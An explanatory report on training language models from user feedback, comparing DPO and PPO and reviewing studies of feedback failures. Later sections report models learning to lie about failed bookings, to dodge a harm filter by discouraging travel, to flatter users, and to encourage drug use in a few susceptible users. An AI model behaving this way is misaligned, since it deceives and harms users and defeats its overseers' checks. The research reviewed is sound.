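Reinforcement learning also spends much of its time generating answers, about five million per run in Meta's experiments. Plain DPO saves this time by training only on stored answers. The saving doesn't come from the DPO loss, since online DPO also has to generate answers.

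PPO is easy to tune badly. Xu and colleagues showed this by adding three improvements one at a time to a basic version of PPO. The table gives the share of introductory programming problems that the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved within five attempts.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO, 64 answers per update | 18.0% |
| With advantages rescaled to a standard range | 38.1% |
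| With much larger batches as well | 42.3% |
| With a slowly changing reference model as well | 44.4% |

Without these changes, PPO halved the model's score. A developer who tried only basic PPO might conclude that reinforcement learning doesn't work. The last change is risky when feedback is scarce and there are no test cases to check the answers, as the DITTO experiments showed.

DPO has fewer settings than PPO but depends more on the starting model. When Xu and colleagues applied DPO to a model fine-tuned on a different dataset from the safety data, the resulting model gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time. Extra supervised fine-tuning on safe answers from the preference data before DPO raised this to 71.8%. PPO reached over 99% from either starting point. On a set of very hard programming problems, the model trained with DPO produced meaningless code after one epoch and solved none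 of them.

Results from Ivison and colleagues give some indication of how much each method makes a model forget. Training with DPO lowered the programming score for three of the five datasets, including a drop from 45.1 to 39.0 with Nectar. PPO didn't lower it for any of them. Factual knowledge hardly changed with either method.

The choice of feedback can harm a model more than the choice of algorithm. Training on choices from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers.

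### Where developers can still train a hosted model

A company that doesn't want to run its own training has fewer options than a year ago. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, and customers who still have access can start training jobs only until 6 January 2027.

Existing fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI shut down GPT-4.1 nano on 23 October 2026 and will shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027. A customer who trains GPT-4.1 mini with DPO on the last day OpenAI allows it will be able to use the resulting model for about eight days.

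Microsoft (2026), which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, published a longer schedule in February. It planned to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini running for a year after training on them ends. The schedule predates OpenAI's announcement in May, so customers may want to check whether it still applies.

Developers can instead train an open model on their own or rented hardware, or through a service from a company such as AWS or Thinking Machines. They then choose when to retire the model, and can use methods that need access to its weights or internal activity. They also take on work that a hosted service may do, such as safety testing. OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories of harmful content and blocks models that fail too many tests. Someone who trains an open model on a few hundred user choices has to arrange such tests themselves. They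 have good reason to do so, because Razin and colleagues measured a drop in refusals after about a dozen DPO updates.

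## When user reactions mislead the model

User feedback can be wrong even when nobody misclicks. People may be polite about a failure they have noticed, be unable to see that a task has failed, or like an answer that is bad for them. These problems need different remedies. For example, a program that analyses users' words closely can learn to recognise politeness, but it can't recover information the users never had.

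### Why a wrong lesson matters more when lessons are few

Suppose a program trains a model every night on attempts that users seemed to approve of, but 10% of these attempts actually failed. If the mistakes are independent and the program uses 21 attempts a night, failures outnumber successes about one night in 740,000. With three attempts, they do so about one night in 36, and with a single attempt, one night in ten.

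The mistakes can also compound, because a model that has learned from failures as if they were successes fails more often the next day. Suppose users consistently say thanks after half of all successes and a tenth of all failures. If the model succeeds 60% of the time, 12% of the thanks will follow failures. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, 64% will.

### Nightly training with five judges

In *Learning through Discernment*, published in November 2026, Kongsilp tested what happens to a model that learns this way for weeks. The study used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters in 127 training runs, or simulated lives, of up to a year. Each run repeats the same cycle:

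1. During the day, the model attempts 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacts to the results in words.
2. A judge decides which attempts become lessons. In the shopping tasks, the model can usually retry after a rejection, and a successful retry also forms a preference pair with the failed attempt.
3. At night, a program trains an adapter on the lessons with supervised fine-tuning and on the pairs with DPO. It also replays recent lessons, so a wrong one can do damage on several nights.
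4. At regular intervals, the updated model takes a test made up of tasks it never trains on.

Kongsilp compared five judges. The table shows the smaller model's test scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, in a simulated online shop. The figure for the feedback sense comes from a separate set of runs.

| Judge | How it chooses lessons | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63.2 |
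| Stated verdict | The user's explicit verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| Feedback sense, first version | A separate frozen model reads the user's reaction | 39.7 |
| Self | The model reflects on its own attempt | 27.0 |
| Self with feedback | The model reflects and also sees the user's words | 23.1 |
| No judge | No training | 14.2 |

Models that judged themselves learned quickly at first but declined in the second week. Without the user's words, they averaged 55 after a week and had lost most of the gain by day 14. In the year-long runs, models that also saw the user's words peaked at an average of 52 around day 6. After two weeks they had dropped to 15, no better than before training, and after a year they scored 5. Four adapter designs also declined in the second week. Between 17% and 47% of the lessons in self-judged runs were failures, which may explain the decline.

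The comparison with the oracle isn't perfectly even, because the oracle's runs had no retries and so produced no preference pairs. Some of the difference may come from DPO training on the pairs in the other runs.

### Polite users and a judge that abstains

The feedback sense takes the user's request and reaction as input, but not what the model did. The feedback sense is frozen, so the model can't change how it is judged. The first version worked fairly well with a simulated user who reacted plainly to each result. Kongsilp then introduced a more realistic user, who sometimes gave up politely, replied vaguely or moved on without comment.

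With this user, three of the five runs using the second version of the feedback sense collapsed to scores between 0 and 3 after the first night. In each of them, the model had trained that night on one to three polite replies from shoppers who had given up, which the judge mistook for success. One shopper who asked for loafers and got nothing replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!", and the judge gave this reaction its highest score. From then on, nearly everything these models learned from was a failure, and they stopped completing purchases. The other two runs reached 55 and 57.

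To fix this, Kongsilp made the third version abstain when a reaction is unclear. It first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result, and only then whether that verdict is good or bad. It learns nothing from silence, sarcasm or thanks for trying. On reactions recorded in the earlier runs, the share of give-ups and polite complaints misread as success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. The test wasn't fully independent, because Kongsilp had built the third version after seeing the second one fail, and its labelling guide included a reaction almost identical to the loafer shopper's.

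Abstaining worked well for two weeks in four of five new runs, which scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the oracle's 63. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on its first night. The other four then declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60. At most 10% of their lessons were failures, but they had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the oracle. Kongsilp doesn't know why they declined. Testing an oracle limited to two lessons a day would show whether having so few lessons was the cause.

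Delaying training until there were more lessons was less effective. With the second version of the judge, Kongsilp trained only after five new lessons had accumulated and gave long attempts no extra weight, but two of five runs still collapsed.

### When the user can't see the outcome

In the shop, the simulated user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp also tested the third version of the feedback sense on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent changes bookings and orders in a database. The customer, played by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, sees only the conversation, so it may sincerely thank the agent even when the agent has charged the wrong card.

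The judge read these reactions correctly, but 80% of the resulting lessons were failed attempts that customers had thanked the agent for. This can happen even when reactions are fairly informative, if most attempts fail. Before training, the judge found approval after 50% of successful retail tasks and 6% of failed ones. The 1.7-billion-parameter model completed about 11% of retail tasks, so at those rates about half of the approved attempts would be failures. On airline tasks, approval was more common after failures (30%) than after successes (6%). This may be partly because some airline requests should be refused.

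The table shows the share of test tasks the larger model completed before and after 30 days, averaged over three runs. The model never practised the telecom tasks.

| Source of lessons | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcomes | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |
| Customers' reactions | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |

The model lost its ability to do airline tasks after learning from user reactions. Training on correct lessons improved that ability but still lowered the overall score from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of the correct lessons came from airline tasks, where the model succeeded most often, so training may have narrowed its skills. The changes in retail scores could be due to chance because there were few runs and the tests were small.

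A model may also learn to hide a failure. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an assistant a booking tool that always returned an error the simulated users couldn't see. They trained the assistant on the users' ratings with repeated rounds of KTO. The users disliked hearing about errors, and the assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through.

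Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only if the user could check the result, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. A return or cancellation could also reveal a failure that the customer missed at first, but it would arrive later than a thank-you, and Kongsilp hasn't tested this approach. Showing the customer the changed booking would address the cause more directly, at least for mistakes a customer can recognise.

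### How closely failed lessons predict the result

Kongsilp pooled 97 of the 14-day shopping runs and compared the share of failed lessons in each run with the run's final score. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a higher share always went with a lower score. Without the oracle's runs, which had no failed lessons, the correlation was −0.61.

The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night gives better evidence, because every run starts at about the same level. In the 20 shopping runs with a feedback sense, seven models learned from a failure on the first night, and six of them ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never received a lesson.

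All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the one in the shop. The models were far smaller than the assistants most people use, and in the shop they mostly learned to finish a purchase. A larger model may judge its own work better, but size alone doesn't make polite reactions easy to interpret. The 32-billion-parameter model that supplied labels for the feedback sense mistook about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions for approval, even though it had written them itself.

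### What users notice and model judges miss

When users are unreliable, another AI model can judge the answers instead. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, from September 2026, gives evidence against relying only on AI judges. The researchers took complaints from 1,000 real conversations and had models revise the answers with and without seeing the complaint. The table shows how often the revision fixed the problem.

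| Model | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then looked at cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged which revision was better, with ties allowed, and chose the successful one in 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3. They found that revisions made without feedback tended to improve style rather than substance, and that the judge favoured stylistic changes.

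Even a vague complaint can help. In a separate test with errors deliberately added to good answers, Qwen3 fixed 49% with no feedback and 60% when told only that something was wrong, which is roughly the information in a thumbs-down.

The results from real conversations need some caution because an AI model decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human annotator's. A revision written in response to a complaint also has an obvious advantage in such a test. The researchers did not train any models on the feedback, so the gains apply only to revising answers.

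Liu and colleagues were less optimistic about user feedback as a training signal. A biased judge may explain some of their results, but it can't explain all of them. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on new answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote without seeing any feedback. Some of the prompts had drawn complaints and others were chosen at random. On WildBench, the random prompts worked at least as well in all four comparisons, so complaints didn't identify better prompts to train on.

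Liu and colleagues also found that, in the LMSYS conversations, the prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Many came from people who were trying to get a chatbot to break its safety rules and praised it when it did. Reinforcing every praised answer would teach the model to comply with such requests.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Sometimes the user understands the answer and sincerely likes it, but it does them no good. In the best-known case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

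OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several already used in training, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward's influence, which had been limiting flattery. The thumbs ratings probably contributed because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

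Adding a reward for predicted thumbs-up ratings can make training favour flattery over honesty, depending on how much weight the reward gets. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.3 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up reward has 30% of the total weight, the honest answer wins by 0.79 to 0.69. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65, even though users' tastes are the same.

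OpenAI's checks missed the problem. The offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and released the update anyway. A trial that measures whether users like the answers can't show when users like them for the wrong reason. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

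Thumbs-up ratings may be riskier to train on than thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, as saying that including any thumbs-up data is risky. The praise for rule-breaking answers in LMSYS supports this distinction.

Later data from another company show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could lead users to believe false things, hand over their moral judgements or act against their own values. Even the most common type of severe case occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

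Ratings were much lower when the conversation showed that a user had acted on the advice, often with signs of regret. But ratings stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't noticed. Asking for a rating later could therefore catch some harmful advice, but not all of it. The study can't show what the same users would have thought of a better answer, and each rating applied to a whole conversation.

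### Models that target a few susceptible users

Williams and colleagues studied what happens when only some users reward harmful answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as a therapy chatbot. Most simulated users rated sound advice highly, but a minority gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit, such as drug use.

Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from background information and encourage the habit, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Before training, it had behaved well in almost every case. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful when trained on such feedback.

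The other 98% of users don't prevent this, because the model can give different answers to different people. RLHI makes beneficial use of the same ability by adding a persona to the prompt. The program's method of selecting training examples may have increased the small group's influence. In each round, it kept the ten highest-rated and ten lowest-rated of 160 conversations. At 2%, about three of the 160 would involve susceptible users. If all three were among the ten highest-rated, they would make up nearly a third of the positive examples.

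A larger comparison found that the danger depends on the setting. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO. Half of the simulated users were susceptible, and the researchers measured how much more harmful the answers to this half became. A positive correlation between model size and this increase means that larger models treated susceptible users worse.

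| Setting | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | −0.84 |
| General chatbot giving personal advice | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models seemed to respond to clear warnings, such as an instruction to act as a therapist or a statement that the user was vulnerable. They were also better at detecting and exploiting subtle cues, such as a message that seemed to seek approval. When Eshuijs and colleagues gave the general chatbot a therapist's role, the link between size and harm disappeared.

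Size alone didn't make the therapy chatbots safe. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. Harmful answers could earn high ratings, but so could safe ones, such as those that asked the user a question. AI models played the users in both studies, and neither study shows how common such users are in practice.

### Extra reward terms and filters

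One remedy is to combine user ratings with a second reward that measures something else. Han and colleagues suggested this for Meta's chatbot after it learned to say goodbye too often, and the main reward had a similar role in GPT-4o until the update weakened it. But the extra reward has to penalise the specific harm. Sharma and colleagues took 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers to each prompt. This barely changed how often the chosen answer was disempowering.

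Williams and colleagues added general safety data to each round of training. This had little effect on the therapy chatbot's behaviour, even when the safety data made up 75% of the total. But it did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer might wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the chatbot's behaviour looked harmful. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every case. In the booking task, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings. The assistant instead began to discourage users from travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather, and the filter was less likely to flag this as harmful.

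### Held-out tests

A test can reveal harmful behaviour only if it includes the situations in which that behaviour occurs. The chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues often scored about the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not change at all. A random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including nobody from a group that small.

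Testing pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's traits would be more sensitive. Williams and colleagues illustrated the contrast with one such pair, in which an independent user and a gullible user make the same request. A developer could write many of these pairs and keep them out of the training data.

The tests also need repeating after each round of training. Eshuijs and colleagues found that neither the models' initial answers nor most existing safety tests predicted which models would become harmful, although a sycophancy test did for the general advice chatbot. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and would block a release over behaviour problems even if user trials looked good.

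AI judges can miss subtle influence, so some tests need people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India. It separates how often a model uses manipulative tactics from whether those tactics change people's beliefs or decisions. A small company would struggle to repeat this after every update, but it could have a few people review the model's answers to its most vulnerable customers.

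### Limits on one user's weight

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a single ordinary user's votes can change what a model tells everyone. An obvious defence is to cap the number of votes counted per person. Suppose 999 customers cast eight votes each and one casts 2,000. That one customer supplies 20% of the votes, but a cap of 20 per person reduces the share to 0.25%.

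None of these studies tests such a cap. The closest evidence concerns wrong labels in general. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers have been deliberately swapped. Such methods limit the damage from bad labels even when nobody knows who supplied them. A cap needs reliable accounts, since one person could otherwise vote under several names. It also discards honest feedback from a company's most active customers.

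A cap also doesn't help when each person has a separate adapter, because all of an adapter's feedback comes from one user. Other customers are then safe from that user's votes, but the user is less protected from the effects of their own votes. Williams and colleagues expect the problems they found to be worse in models trained for individual users.
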